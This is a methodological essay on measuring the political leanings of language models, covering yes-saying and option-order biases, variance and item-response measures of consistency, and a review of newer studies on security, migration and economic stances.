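Barmettler found something similar with real Swiss referendums. Two models voted "no" on 83 to 94 per cent of them, at about the same rate for progressive and conservative proposals. He interprets this as an aversion to change, but a habit of answering "no" would produce the same figures.

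A habit of rejecting statements reverses the sign of every score in the table above. Under a plain average, a model that always disagrees gets −0.53 on welfare and −0.47 on law and order. If a newer model has this habit and still supports both, its real support is probably stronger than its scores indicate. Researchers therefore have to measure each model's tendency to agree or disagree, rather than apply one standard correction for yes-saying to all models.

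### The order of the options

Models may also favour an option because of its position in a list. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, cites work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues in which political survey answers could become statistically random after correction for this effect. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) reports that random answers on political tests land close to the political centre on average, so a preference for certain positions in the list should not by itself make a model look left-wing.

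That argument is reasonable for answer order, which usually isn't consistently tied to left or right. It doesn't apply to yes-saying, because a model that always agrees isn't answering at random, and its score depends on the balance of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. In the 2024 study, Ceron and colleagues also reversed the order of the options and dropped the statements on which a model's answer changed, so answer order is unlikely to explain the law-and-order result.

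Paired comparisons avoid yes-saying because the model chooses between two statements and has no "agree" option to favour. The order of the statements can still affect the choice, but researchers can measure this effect by asking about each pair twice, with the statements swapped. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a model called JEV this way in replications of political science studies. Swapping the statements changed the choice in 8.8 per cent of pairs in one study and 8.5 per cent in another. When the researchers repeated 493 identical requests, only 1.4 per cent of the choices changed, so most of the changes after swapping were not due to chance.

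The order of the statements had little effect. In the first study, JEV favoured the second statement by 3.6 percentage points, although its documented tendency is to favour the first. In the other study, it had almost no overall preference for either position. The scores from the two orders correlated at 0.98. A test that uses only one order can't separate an order effect from a real preference.

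### Safety statements and uncertain coding

Support for law and order might also reflect statements that few people would oppose. Many left-wing voters, for instance, might also support giving the police better equipment. Agreeing with that proposal reveals little about a model's politics, yet the domain score counts the answer as a full step to the right. Most of the prompts in the 2024 study also asked whether a proposal would benefit or harm society, which makes it easy to approve of any proposal that promises safety.

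Some of the statements are harder to accept. The German proposal to allow facial recognition in public places and the Swiss one to limit the secret services' online tracking both involve a trade-off between security and privacy. It is unclear how many of the 19 statements involve such a trade-off. The dataset includes the parties' own answers, so anyone could recalculate the score using only the statements on which left-wing and right-wing parties gave opposite answers.

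The three coders also agreed less on law and order than on any other domain, as the full set of figures shows.

| Domain | Agreement between coders (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Restrictive migration policy | 0.88 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.85 |
| Expanded environmental protection | 0.79 |
| Liberal economic policy | 0.78 |
| Liberal society | 0.73 |
| Expanded welfare state | 0.72 |
| Restrictive financial policy | 0.65 |
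| Law and order | 0.58 |

The subject itself seems difficult, and not only for these three people. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues had two language models classify the stances of training documents, and both had their lowest precision on law and order, at 0.69 compared with averages of 0.77 and 0.78.

With so few opposing statements, a single coding decision can change the score a lot. A model that agrees with 7 of the 14 supporting statements and 1 of the 5 opposing ones scores +0.3 under the balanced formula. If the coders had left out the one opposing statement it agreed with, it would score 7/14 − 0/4 = +0.5. If they had added another opposing statement that it agreed with, it would score 7/14 − 2/6 = +0.17. On the liberal economy, one such decision would change the score by only about 0.03. Random coding errors tend to pull scores towards zero, so they are a poor explanation for support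 that appeared in three models, but they make its size very uncertain.

### What a balanced questionnaire needs

The simplest remedy is to have equal numbers of supporting and opposing statements in every domain. Law and order would need nine more opposing statements to match the 14 supporting ones. Alternatively, researchers can use equal numbers of original and reversed versions of each statement. If there are three of each and the sign is flipped for the reversed versions, a model that agrees with everything scores zero on every statement.

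Recoding the answers so that high values always point in the same political direction makes the scores comparable. It doesn't rule out an effect of yes-saying, because the balance of left-leaning and right-leaning statements stays the same. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) recodes its items this way but still warns that yes-saying may affect the agree/disagree format, and it adds open-text answers for some of its tests.

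If a questionnaire is already fixed, scoring left-coded and right-coded statements separately can make up for the imbalance between them. Faulborn and colleagues do this before combining the two scores, so a model that always agrees or always disagrees scores zero. The same method would work within a policy domain if enough reliable answers remained for each kind of statement. Researchers should therefore report how many statements of each kind passed their tests, what share of answers agree, and what score constant agreement would earn.

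They should also ask each question with the answer options in both orders, and publish how closely the coders agreed in each domain. For law and order, it would be worth repeating the analysis with only the statements that all the coders classified the same way and on which left-wing and right-wing parties disagree. That may leave few of the 19 statements, in which case the domain needs new questions before anyone can score it with confidence.

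## Measuring consistency within and between policy domains

Using equal numbers of supporting and opposing statements keeps a model's tendency to agree from shifting its domain score, but a score near zero can still have at least four meanings. In the 2024 study, for instance, the larger models took no clear side on migration. In the table, a researcher asks a model 12 questions about migration, 30 times each, and codes every right-wing answer as +1 and every left-wing answer as −1.

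| Meaning of the zero | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Firm answers that cancel out | Always right-wing on six questions, always left-wing on the other six | Look at each question separately |
| Unstable answers | About 15 right-wing and 15 left-wing answers to every question | Repeat each question and vary its wording |
| Moderate answers | "Rather yes" or "rather no" every time | Offer graded answers |
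| Too few usable answers | One right-wing answer, one left-wing answer and ten refusals | Count the usable answers |

The difference matters to users because a model with unstable answers, unlike one with firm answers, may give opposite replies to two people who ask about asylum.

Repeating a question helps only if something can change between attempts. Many researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. The model then gives nearly the same answer each time, even if it was close to choosing the other one and a small change of wording could switch its answer. Alali and colleagues varied the wording, but they also reversed the question, translated it, and added an argument for the opposing side or for both sides. Of the 216 stances they recorded, 118 stayed the same throughout. xAI's Grok-3-mini changed its stance on five issues and Mistral-7B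 on 19. Some of these changes don't count as unreliability, since a model that changes its answer after reading a counterargument has received new information, but a change after a synonym is swapped does.

Researchers can't assume that a large model is stable, either. Ceron and colleagues found that larger models were generally more reliable. However, *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which builds its test from politicians' social media posts, reports improvement with size only in DeepSeek's models, and not in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. One explanation it offers is that the models its researchers could run locally were all too small.

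Moderate answers disappear if the only options are "yes" and "no". A model that would choose "rather yes" on half of the questions and "rather no" on the rest then appears to hold firm, opposing views. Graded answers, coded as +0.5 and −0.5, distinguish moderate views from firm ones. A neutral option is less helpful. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* that research on human surveys suggests a middle category makes answers ambiguous, and that choosing "maybe" isn't the same as declining to answer.

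Wachter and colleagues had models respond in free text to 105 statements on American politics. Another language model sorted the replies into four levels of agreement and a separate category for avoiding the question. The researchers first estimated each model's tendency to avoid statements, then estimated its political lean from the remaining answers alone. ChatGPT 3.5 avoided 92.55 per cent of the statements, and Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, avoided 55.02 per cent. In a typical run, ChatGPT 3.5 therefore took a position on only about eight statements across all subjects, including taxes, welfare, guns and immigration. They conclude that off-the-shelf models are less ideological than earlier studies reported. This conclusion describes what users of these two models would see, but eight answers are too few to show that a model is balanced on any one subject.

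### What the variance of the answers measures

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, measured consistency directly by looking at how much a respondent's answers vary. In the 2026 version of their study, they told 43 models to answer as US voters and gave them 46 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. They coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance, which is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean.

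The average model had a variance of 0.60, compared with an average of 0.61 for voters who identify as strong Democrats or strong Republicans and about 0.79 for the median voter. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that models are roughly as consistent as the most partisan voters. They write in their introduction that most models cluster around the median voter, but these figures don't support that.

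When an answer can only be +1 or −1, the variance adds nothing to the mean. The square of every answer is 1, so

variance = average of the squared answers − mean² = 1 − mean².

A variance of 0.60 corresponds to a mean of 0.63 or −0.63, with about 82 per cent of the answers on one side. On 46 questions, that means 37 or 38 answers on one side and eight or nine on the other. The same conversion gives 81 per cent for a variance of 0.61 and 73 per cent for 0.79.

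The comparison with partisans therefore only reflects how one-sided the answers are overall. If a model gives 38 liberal answers and eight conservative ones, its variance is the same whether all eight concern policing or each concerns a different subject. A model with a stronger overall lean automatically counts as more consistent, which also affects Aldahoul and colleagues' comparison of base and instruction-tuned models. They argue that moderate averages hide strongly partisan positions on particular issues, but the evidence for this has to come from their separate scores for each issue, because the variance can't show it.

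The conversion also changes how to read their results for Congress and the Supreme Court. They coded a model's vote as +1 if it matched the majority of Republicans and −1 if it matched the majority of Democrats. The median variance was 0.66 on bills and 0.99 on court cases, and they describe the models as split about evenly between the parties. That is correct for the court cases, where 0.99 means a split of 55 to 45. But 0.66 means a split of 79 to 21, almost as one-sided as the survey answers.

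For members of Congress, the median variance was 0.19, which corresponds to voting with one's own party 95 per cent of the time. The comparison with the models works for votes that divide the parties, but if most Republicans and most Democrats voted the same way, a matching vote doesn't show which party a model is closer to.

### Splitting the variance

Researchers can find out where the inconsistency lies by dividing the variance into two parts. If every domain has the same number of questions,

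total variance = average variance within domains + variance of the domain means.

Two hypothetical models each answer 12 questions on welfare, 12 on the environment, and 12 on law and order. Model A gives the left-wing answer to every question on welfare and the environment and the right-wing answer to every question on law and order. Model B gives eight left-wing and four right-wing answers in each domain. Both models give 24 left-wing and 12 right-wing answers in total, so if left-wing answers score −1 and right-wing answers score +1, both have an overall mean of −1/3 and a variance of 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. All of the variance is between domains for model A and within domains for model B.

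If researchers ask each question several times, they can split the variance within domains further, into variance between questions and variance between repeated answers to the same question. Model C gives the left-wing answer two times out of three, whatever the question. It has the same mean and variance as the other models, but all of its variance is between repeated answers.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
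|---|---|---|---|
| Mean for welfare | −1 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Mean for the environment | −1 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Mean for law and order | +1 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Total variance | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Between domains | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Between questions in the same domain | 0 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Between repeated answers to the same question | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |

On a left-right scale, all three models would be moderately left-wing. However, A has within-domain but not cross-domain consistency, B lacks within-domain consistency, and C is too unreliable for either term to apply.

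With only one answer per question, C usually looks like a slightly uneven version of B. Aldahoul and colleagues checked whether answers were stable by rewording their instruction to the models. They call the positions "essentially invariant", with a kappa of about 0.7 between the new and original answers for the 33 models that took a stance often enough. If half of the answers would match by chance, a kappa of 0.7 means that 85 per cent match and about one in seven changes. The survey has roughly six questions for each of its eight issue areas, so about one answer per area changes, which is enough to move that area's mean by a third of a point but has much less effect on an overall score.

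The variance between domains can be large even if a model never switches sides. If a model gives only left-wing answers on welfare and the environment, and eight left-wing answers out of 12 on law and order, the between-domain part of the variance is about 0.10, although the model leans left in all three domains. The domain means therefore have to appear alongside the variance.

Chance also creates differences between domains. If the subject of a question had no influence on the answers, the average share of the variance between domains would still be

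(number of domains − 1) / (number of questions − 1).

That is 2/35, or 6 per cent, in the example with three domains, and 7/45, or 16 per cent, for 46 questions in eight domains. Researchers can check a result by shuffling the questions among the domains many times and recalculating the share each time. If the real share isn't clearly larger than the shuffled ones, the domains explain little.

### Why an item response model doesn't solve the problem

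Aldahoul and colleagues also used a measure from item response theory, a set of statistical methods for estimating a person's ability from test answers. In politics, a position on the left-right scale takes the place of ability. Under the two-parameter model, the probability of a right-wing answer to question j is

P_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ − b_j))).

Here θ is the respondent's position. The location b_j is the position where both answers are equally likely, and the discrimination a_j determines how sharply the probability rises around that point. A question that separates left from right well has high discrimination.

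Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, explain how the estimate of θ depends on the answers. Let x_j be 1 for a right-wing answer and 0 for a left-wing one. The estimate is the value of θ that solves

Σ a_j x_j = Σ a_j P_j(θ).

The answers appear only on the left-hand side of the equation, in a single weighted sum. The weights are the same for every respondent, and if all questions have the same discrimination, the sum amounts to a plain count, as *Microstate Response Model* (2026) points out. Two respondents with the same weighted sum therefore get the same position, even if they gave left-wing and right-wing answers to different questions.

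They get the same standard error too. Its usual formula is

standard error = 1 / √(Σ a_j² P_j(1 − P_j)),

which depends only on the estimated position and on the questions. Aldahoul and colleagues used a version that adds a prior assumption about likely positions, but the answers still enter only through the weighted sum. If all 36 questions in the example have the same discrimination, A and B get identical positions and identical standard errors.

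Aldahoul and colleagues treat the inverse of the standard error as a measure of inconsistency. It was about 4.5 for strong partisans, 5.4 for weak partisans and 5.6 for the median voter. The measure is an odd choice because a high value normally means a precise estimate. They justify it by noting that the questions give the most information about people in the middle of the scale. This follows from the formula, in which P(1 − P) is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely but 0.09 when one has a probability of 90 per cent.

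The measure therefore indicates how close a respondent is to the middle. A voter who accepts every mild conservative proposal and rejects every strong one answers as a perfectly consistent centrist would, but the measure would count this voter as highly inconsistent. The results agree with those from the variance because both measures depend mainly on how far a respondent is from the centre, so the two sets of results don't confirm each other independently.

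Takayama and Shimizu found the same limitation with MMLU, a benchmark of knowledge questions. They plotted the models' average scores against their estimated abilities, and the points formed two branches, one made up mostly of models derived from Mistral's. When they weighted the answers by discrimination, the branches merged almost completely. They attribute the merging to the estimation equation and warn that it isn't independent evidence that the differences between model families have disappeared.

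### Checking the pattern with person-fit statistics

Person-fit statistics use the information that the weighted sum leaves out. They measure how likely a respondent's exact pattern of answers is, given the respondent's estimated position. One of the most popular is

l_z = (log-likelihood of the actual answers − its expected value) / its standard deviation.

The log-likelihood is the sum of the log probabilities of the answers given. A strongly negative l_z means that the pattern of answers is unlikely for someone in that position.

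Felt, Castaneda and colleagues (2017), in *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research*, tried a version of this on 394 people treated for Cushing's syndrome, a hormonal disorder. The patients answered 12 questions about their quality of life. None had an unusual total score, but 18 had unusual combinations of answers. One possible reason they mention is that a patient had severe problems in one area of life and none in the others. This pattern resembles that of a model whose leanings differ between policy domains.

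*Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) applies the same statistic to language models' answers on medical benchmarks and reports that unusual answer patterns were more common where a model's estimated ability was low.

For models A and B, l_z depends on whose answers serve as the standard. Suppose a researcher estimates the locations of the 36 questions from voters' answers and gives every question the same discrimination. Voters in the same overall position as the two models give 12 right-wing answers on average, but may distribute them differently. The table gives l_z for two imaginary electorates.

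| Right-wing answers among comparable voters | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on law and order, 40% on the other subjects | −4.4 | −0.7 |
| 80% on law and order, 10% on the other subjects | +2.3 | −5.3 |

In the electorate where comparable voters lean left on law and order, A stands out and B looks normal. In the electorate where most of these voters combine left-wing views on welfare and the environment with a hard line on crime, A fits the pattern even better than expected, and B is unusual. Person fit therefore measures whether a respondent combines positions in the usual way. This is useful to know about a model, but person fit won't detect a split between domains that is common among voters.

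Researchers have to estimate the position from the same answers whose fit they want to test. This makes l_z vary less than the normal distribution implies, so the usual cut-offs miss some unusual patterns. The corrected statistic, l_z*, removes this problem in long tests, and *Simplicity Above Elegance* (Sinharay, 2026) derives a simpler formula for it. *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* notes that l_z is most sensitive to random answering and less sensitive to other patterns, such as choosing the same option every time.

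*Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items* compares l_z* with two alternatives. The first counts Guttman errors, which in politics would be cases where a respondent rejects a mild right-wing proposal but accepts a stronger one. The second, U3, also measures departures from the expected order but becomes unreliable with few questions. Random answers and a sharp split between domains can both produce an unusual value on any of these statistics, so an unusual value is a reason to look at the domain means.

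### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, measured consistency without placing the models on a left-right scale. They used GPT-4 to write questions about controversial and uncontroversial topics in the United States, China, Germany and Japan. The dataset has more than 8,000 questions, including translations, on over 300 topics. They compared each model's answers across paraphrases of a question, different questions on the same topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations. The models included GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

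Moore and colleagues test reliability by comparing answers to paraphrases, and they come close to testing within-domain consistency by comparing answers to different questions on the same topic. But their topics, such as euthanasia, are much narrower than a policy domain. Each controversial American topic has about five questions, and they deleted topics whose questions were too loosely related. They deleted education reform, for example, because the need for reform and the value of standardised tests seemed to be separate matters. Law and order, which covers the army as well as criminal penalties, would be unlikely to pass this check. A model could therefore answer consistently within their topics and still be inconsistent within a policy domain.

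For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probability that a model assigned to each option instead of only its final choice. To compare two sets of probabilities, P and P′, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

D(P, P′) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ p′ log(p′/m),

where m is the average of p and p′ for each option. It is zero if the two sets are identical and grows as they move apart. For several questions, they found the central set of probabilities with the smallest average divergence from all the others and used that average as the measure of inconsistency.

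With two options, the measure has a maximum of about 0.46, which a model reaches if it always answers "support" on half of the questions and always answers "oppose" on the other half. With natural logarithms, the formula as printed gives 0.22 in that case. The square root of that is about 0.46, so the published figures are presumably square roots of the divergence.

Eighty-four people each answered several related questions about one controversial American topic. The table compares them with Llama 3 70B and its base model.

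| Respondent | Average topic inconsistency | Lowest topic | Highest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, base model | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3, instruction-tuned | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

The instruction-tuned model was completely consistent on women's rights but scored about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum for inconsistency. The base model's consistency varied much less from topic to topic. Moore and colleagues conclude that large models are about as consistent as people, or more so, and that base models are generally more consistent than tuned ones.

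However, a low inconsistency score can't show on its own that a model has a stable stance. A model that assigns 50 per cent to "support" and 50 per cent to "oppose" on every question takes no position, but its inconsistency is zero because all the sets of probabilities are identical. Moore and colleagues wanted to distinguish such a model from one that is certain of opposite answers at different times, and their measure does this well.

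This may explain part of the base model's result. Its scores would be low and even if its probabilities stayed near 50 per cent whatever the question, although the scores don't prove that this happened. Moore and colleagues also define a measure of average support for each topic, which would show whether it did. A model that always fully supports a policy and one that is undecided both score zero for inconsistency, but their average support would be 100 and 50 per cent respectively.

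The comparison with people has a related weakness, because people could only answer yes or no. A person who leans 60 to 40 towards support on each of five questions, and answers three in favour and two against, would score close to the maximum for inconsistency, while a model with the same leaning would score zero. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overestimated human inconsistency. When they used a measure based only on final choices, the gap between people and models shrank. Their figures are decent evidence that the models weren't much less consistent than people, but they don't establish that the models were more consistent.

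Yes-saying could also affect their finding that models are more consistent on uncontroversial topics. Among the American questions in English, "yes" means support for the topic in 94 per cent of the uncontroversial ones but only 65 per cent of the controversial ones. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore look consistent on national parks but inconsistent on euthanasia.

### Reporting a domain profile with its uncertainty

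A useful report of a domain profile gives readers enough detail to tell which of the four meanings a zero has and to judge whether two domains really differ. The following steps need no special software.

1. State how many questions each domain contains and how many the model answered. List refusals and neutral answers separately.

2. Ask each question repeatedly, with paraphrases, a reversed version and both orders of the answer options. Average the answers to get one score per question between −1 and +1. If the conclusions are supposed to hold for more than one language, vary that as well, since *Navigating the digital spectrum* reports that a change of language often moved models by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a political compass.

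3. Publish the mean for each domain together with the variance between questions and the variance between repeated answers to the same question. If the mean is near zero, a high variance between questions indicates firm answers that cancel out, and a high variance between repeated answers indicates instability.

4. Calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole questions, keeping all the answers to a question together. Thirty answers to each of 12 questions are not 360 independent pieces of evidence about a domain. Takayama and Shimizu group the answers by question in the same way when they estimate the uncertainty of a model's ability. With eight firm left-wing answers and four firm right-wing ones, the mean is −0.33 and the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.87 to +0.20, so even a majority of two to one doesn't establish a left-wing stance. If all 12 answers fall on the same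 side, resampling gives an interval with no width at all. A standard interval for proportions, such as Wilson's, is better here and puts the mean between about 0.51 and 1 on that side.

5. Before claiming that two domains differ, calculate an interval for the difference between them. Suppose a model gives eight left-wing answers out of 12 on welfare and eight right-wing answers out of 12 on law and order. The means differ by 0.67, but the interval runs from about −0.09 to +1.42. Twelve questions per domain are enough to detect a split like model A's, but often too few for a weaker one.

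6. Repeat at least some of the questions in free text and report the results separately. In *Framing the Narrative*, scores from multiple-choice and open-text answers correlated at only 0.58 and fell on the same side of the political scale in 70.6 per cent of cases.

An entry for migration might then read: "mean 0.00, 95 per cent interval −0.57 to +0.57; 12 of 12 questions answered; six firmly left-wing, six firmly right-wing". This would show that the model takes left-wing or right-wing positions on migration depending on the question.

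## Security, migration and the economy in newer models

The models in the 2024 study came out in 2022 and 2023. Researchers have since tested many more, some from spring 2026, and a few studies report results by policy area. Most newer models are still clearly on the left on welfare, health care and the environment. Results vary more on security, migration and the economy, partly because each study compares the models with something different.

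### How the newer studies work

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues tested three families of open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, on the European statements from the 2024 study. They chose these families because their training texts don't overlap, so a stance that all three share can't come from texts they have in common. Only OLMo 3 is recent. Falcon 2 dates from 2024 and Pythia from 2023, and all three are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers didn't compare the models with voters or politicians.

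Barmettler gave 72 models the 2023 Smartvote questionnaire and kept the 66 that answered enough of it. They belong to 27 model families from five countries, and he collected their answers between January 2025 and March 2026. Every prompt was in German and included Smartvote's background information and its arguments for and against the proposal. He excluded eight budget questions, which need a different answer format, leaving 67 questions in 13 categories, or about five per category.

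He compared the models with 184 members of the Swiss National Council: 83 from the right-wing SVP or the centre-right FDP, 62 from the Social Democrats or the Greens, and 39 from two centre parties. Because more of these members are on the right than on the left, their average isn't a neutral midpoint.

Aldahoul and colleagues compared their 43 models with American voters on eight issues. For each issue, they placed answers on the line along which voters differed most, scaled so that the average strong Democrat is at 0 and the average strong Republican is at 1. The median voter is at about 0.3 on a typical issue. They published positions for 39 models, leaving out four that refused too often or whose answers were unstable or depended on the order of the options. They made the comparison twice, using survey questions from 2022 and then from 2024. The 2024 set adds taxes but combines policing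 with gun control.

Across both surveys, about half of the positions are to the left of the average strong Democrat, and about 3 per cent are to the right of the average strong Republican. In the 2022 results, 12 of the 312 positions are that far to the right. Five concern gun control and three concern policing, while none concerns health care, climate or government spending.

The last study is less specific about policy. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models three online political quizzes, ten times each. One quiz, SapplyValues, scores attitudes to authority separately from cultural progressivism, so it gives some indication of the models' stances on state power.

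The table shows the direction of each result. The counts for the American survey use the 2022 questions unless it says otherwise.

| Domain | Study | Models | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues | OLMo 3, Falcon 2, Pythia | almost no stance, except in Pythia |
| Security | Barmettler | 66 | no significant difference from Swiss parliamentarians |
| Policing | Aldahoul and colleagues | 39 | 28 left of the median US voter, 6 close to it, 5 well to the right |
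| Authority in general | Sakhawat and colleagues | 26 | 21 lean towards authority on one quiz, 23 towards liberty on another |
| Migration | Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues | OLMo 3, Falcon 2, Pythia | against restrictions, except Pythia |
| Migration | Barmettler | 66 | left of Swiss parliamentarians |
| Migration | Aldahoul and colleagues | 39 | 20 level with strong Democrats, 16 right of the median US voter |
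| Economy | Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues | OLMo 3, Falcon 2, Pythia | against a liberal economy; mostly against a restrictive financial policy |
| Economy | Barmettler | 66 | left of Swiss parliamentarians |
| Government spending | Aldahoul and colleagues | 39 | 36 left of strong Democrats |
| Taxes (2024 questions) | Aldahoul and colleagues | 39 | mostly level with the median US voter or to the right |
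| Economy | Sakhawat and colleagues | 26 | 25 on the left |

### Security

The support for law and order that stood out in 2024 is almost absent from the newer study, which used the same statements. OLMo 3 and Falcon 2 showed only a very weak stance on law and order, weaker than their stances in other domains. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues conclude that models have no strong preference on this issue.

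Yes-saying can't explain this result, because it would raise the law-and-order score. A real score near zero could therefore even hide mild opposition.

Pythia had a stronger stance on law and order, but I would not build anything on it.

 It is a base model, it gave many invalid answers, and it had no statistically significant stance in four of the eight domains.

Security is also one of the four categories in which Barmettler found no significant difference between the models and Swiss parliamentarians, along with foreign policy, ethics, and democracy and media. In the other nine, the models were significantly further left. He publishes no scores for individual categories, so the models may closely match the average member on security, or their answers to about five questions may have varied too much to show a difference. If they do match the average, they are presumably to the right of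 the Social Democrats and the Greens, which pull the average left. That would make them moderate on security by Swiss standards and far from the SVP's hard line.

On the American policing questions, the models spread out more than on most other issues. Sixteen are to the left of the average strong Democrat, including GPT-4o at −0.52. Another 12 are between 0.10 and 0.19, well to the left of the median voter at 0.43. GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet almost match the median voter at 0.44. Five models are far to the right: Mistral Small in its 2024 version (0.81), Mistral Large (0.84), DeepSeek V3.2 (1.11), Calme 3.3 (1.22) and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE (1.45).

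These right-wing positions aren't consistent across models from the same company. DeepSeek V4 Flash is at −0.52, more than one and a half points to the left of DeepSeek V3.2. The 2026 version of Mistral Small is at −0.21, and the smaller Phi 3.5 Mini is at −0.20. With so few questions on each issue, two or three different answers may be enough to produce gaps like these. A strongly conservative score on policing is therefore weak evidence about a company's other models, or even about the next version of the same model.

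Mistral Large also changes sides between the two surveys. On the 2024 questions, which cover guns and policing together, it scores −0.28. Most other models go the other way, and more than half score 0.72 or higher, compared with 0.08 for the median voter. These high scores are the most right-wing result for newer models in any of the studies, but they can't be attributed to policing. Several models were already conservative on guns on the 2022 questions, where Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Grok 3 and Grok 4 all scored 1.05 on gun control and no more than 0.44 on policing. In the United States, support for gun rights and support for the police both count as conservative, but someone who favours strict policing might well want fewer guns on the street.

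Quiz results depend heavily on which questions are asked. The Political Compass Test puts 25 of the 26 models tested by Sakhawat and colleagues in its left-libertarian quarter, but a "libertarian" score may mainly reflect a model's views on religion and family life and reveal very little about its views on the police. The test's social axis has almost no correlation with the SapplyValues authority scale (0.03). Its correlation with cultural progressivism is much stronger, though the paper reports it as 0.64 in one place and 0.72 in another.

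On SapplyValues, 21 of the 26 models lean towards authority, and all 21 are also on the economic left. This resembles the 2024 pattern, but the authority scores are low, at 2.1 or less, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro reaches 7.4 on the progressive scale. On the third quiz, 8Values, which also measures liberty against authority, 23 models lean towards liberty. Eighteen models lean towards authority on SapplyValues but towards liberty on 8Values. GPT-4.1 has the highest authority score on SapplyValues and one of the higher liberty scores on 8Values.

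### Migration

In 2024, the larger models took no clear side on migration. On the same statements, OLMo 3 and Falcon 2 oppose a restrictive policy, and only Pythia slightly supports one. The opposition from OLMo 3 and Falcon 2 is firmer evidence of a left-wing stance than most of the other results, because the migration statements are evenly split between for and against a restrictive policy, so a tendency to agree with any statement has little effect.

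Barmettler's models are also to the left of the average Swiss parliamentarian on migration, but a model with centrist views probably would be too. Almost a third of the members in his comparison belong to the SVP, which campaigns for strict limits on immigration.

The American results are less divided than they look. Aldahoul and colleagues describe most models as falling between the two groups of partisans on immigration, but in the 2022 results, 20 of the 39 models score exactly 0.00, the same as the average strong Democrat. Nine more score 0.50 and four score 0.94. A handful of yes/no questions would be expected to produce this many identical scores, since a single answer moves a model by about half the distance between the parties.

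The questions include whether to spend another $25 billion on border security and whether to halve legal immigration over ten years. A model that supports the spending but opposes the cut could easily end up to the right of the median voter, who is at 0.44. Sixteen models are to the right of the median voter, nine of them by only 0.06. On the 2024 questions, five of those nine, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Grok 4, drop to −0.04, and the other four are at 0.41, level with the median voter.

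GLM 5 Turbo, a Chinese model, is one exception. It scores 1.92 on immigration in 2022, almost a full point to the right of the average strong Republican, but is far to the left of strong Democrats on government spending (−1.23) and health care (−0.90). Its average would hide this unusually sharp split, which differs from the split between welfare and policing. Mistral Large, another exception, is almost the reverse, with the most left-wing score of all on immigration (−0.46) and a very conservative one on policing.

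### The economy

Among economic issues, the models lean left most clearly on public services. On government spending, 36 of the 39 models are to the left of the average strong Democrat, and on health care, 35 are. Most of them have identical scores, −0.24 on spending and −0.21 on health care.

On taxes, however, only a handful of models are to the left of the median voter, who is at 0.08 on the 2024 questions, close to the average strong Democrat. Many models are level with the median voter, and about 15, including Grok 3 and Grok 4, score above 0.6. Aldahoul and colleagues correctly report that most models fall between the partisans on taxes, but because the median voter is so close to the Democrats, a position halfway between the parties is well to the right of ordinary voters.

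A model can therefore favour higher spending but oppose some of the taxes that would pay for it, as many voters do. In a study that reports a single economic score, this combination would look like a mild left-wing lean.

The three quizzes give much more similar results on economics than on authority. The Political Compass economic scale correlates at 0.92 with the 8Values scale and 0.91 with the SapplyValues scale. On SapplyValues, Grok 4 is the only one of the 26 models on the economic right, with a score of 1.5, and it is close to the centre on the other two quizzes.

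The most obvious change since 2024 is in the responses to the European statements. The larger models in the earlier study moderately supported a liberal economy and a restrictive financial policy. OLMo 3 and Falcon 2 oppose both, while Pythia opposes a liberal economy and is undecided on restrictive financial policy. The models Barmettler tested were also to the left of parliament on economic questions, even though he had to leave out the budget questions, which often divide left and right most sharply.

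The apparent leftward shift in models' economic stances may partly reflect a change in scoring. With the later study's method, a model that always agreed would score about −0.08 on a liberal economy and −0.10 on a restrictive financial policy, so a tendency to agree could explain only a weak left-wing score. Scoring the 2024 answers with the newer method would show how much of the shift comes from the models.

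### Answers to real users' questions

Few users force a model to pick an option, as questionnaires do. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore gave five newer models the users' questions from 1,019 real political conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three other models then classified each answer as liberal, conservative or neutral, without being given the name of the model that wrote it. The results cover the 883 conversations for which all three judges gave a valid verdict, and each label required agreement from at least two of them.

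Most answers were neutral, ranging from 64 per cent for Mistral Large 3 to 81 per cent for the original GPT answers. Liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones for every model. The gap was largest for Mistral Large 3, at 23.5 percentage points, and smallest for the original GPT answers, at 6.3 points.

The results by topic don't support a general preference for law and order. On criminal justice reform and the abolition of the death penalty, the original answers were typically neutral, while most of the newer models gave liberal ones. Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3 32B were the most liberal on criminal justice and on economic systems. Mistral Large 3's result contrasts sharply with Mistral Large's score of 0.84 on the policing questions, although the two may not be the same version.

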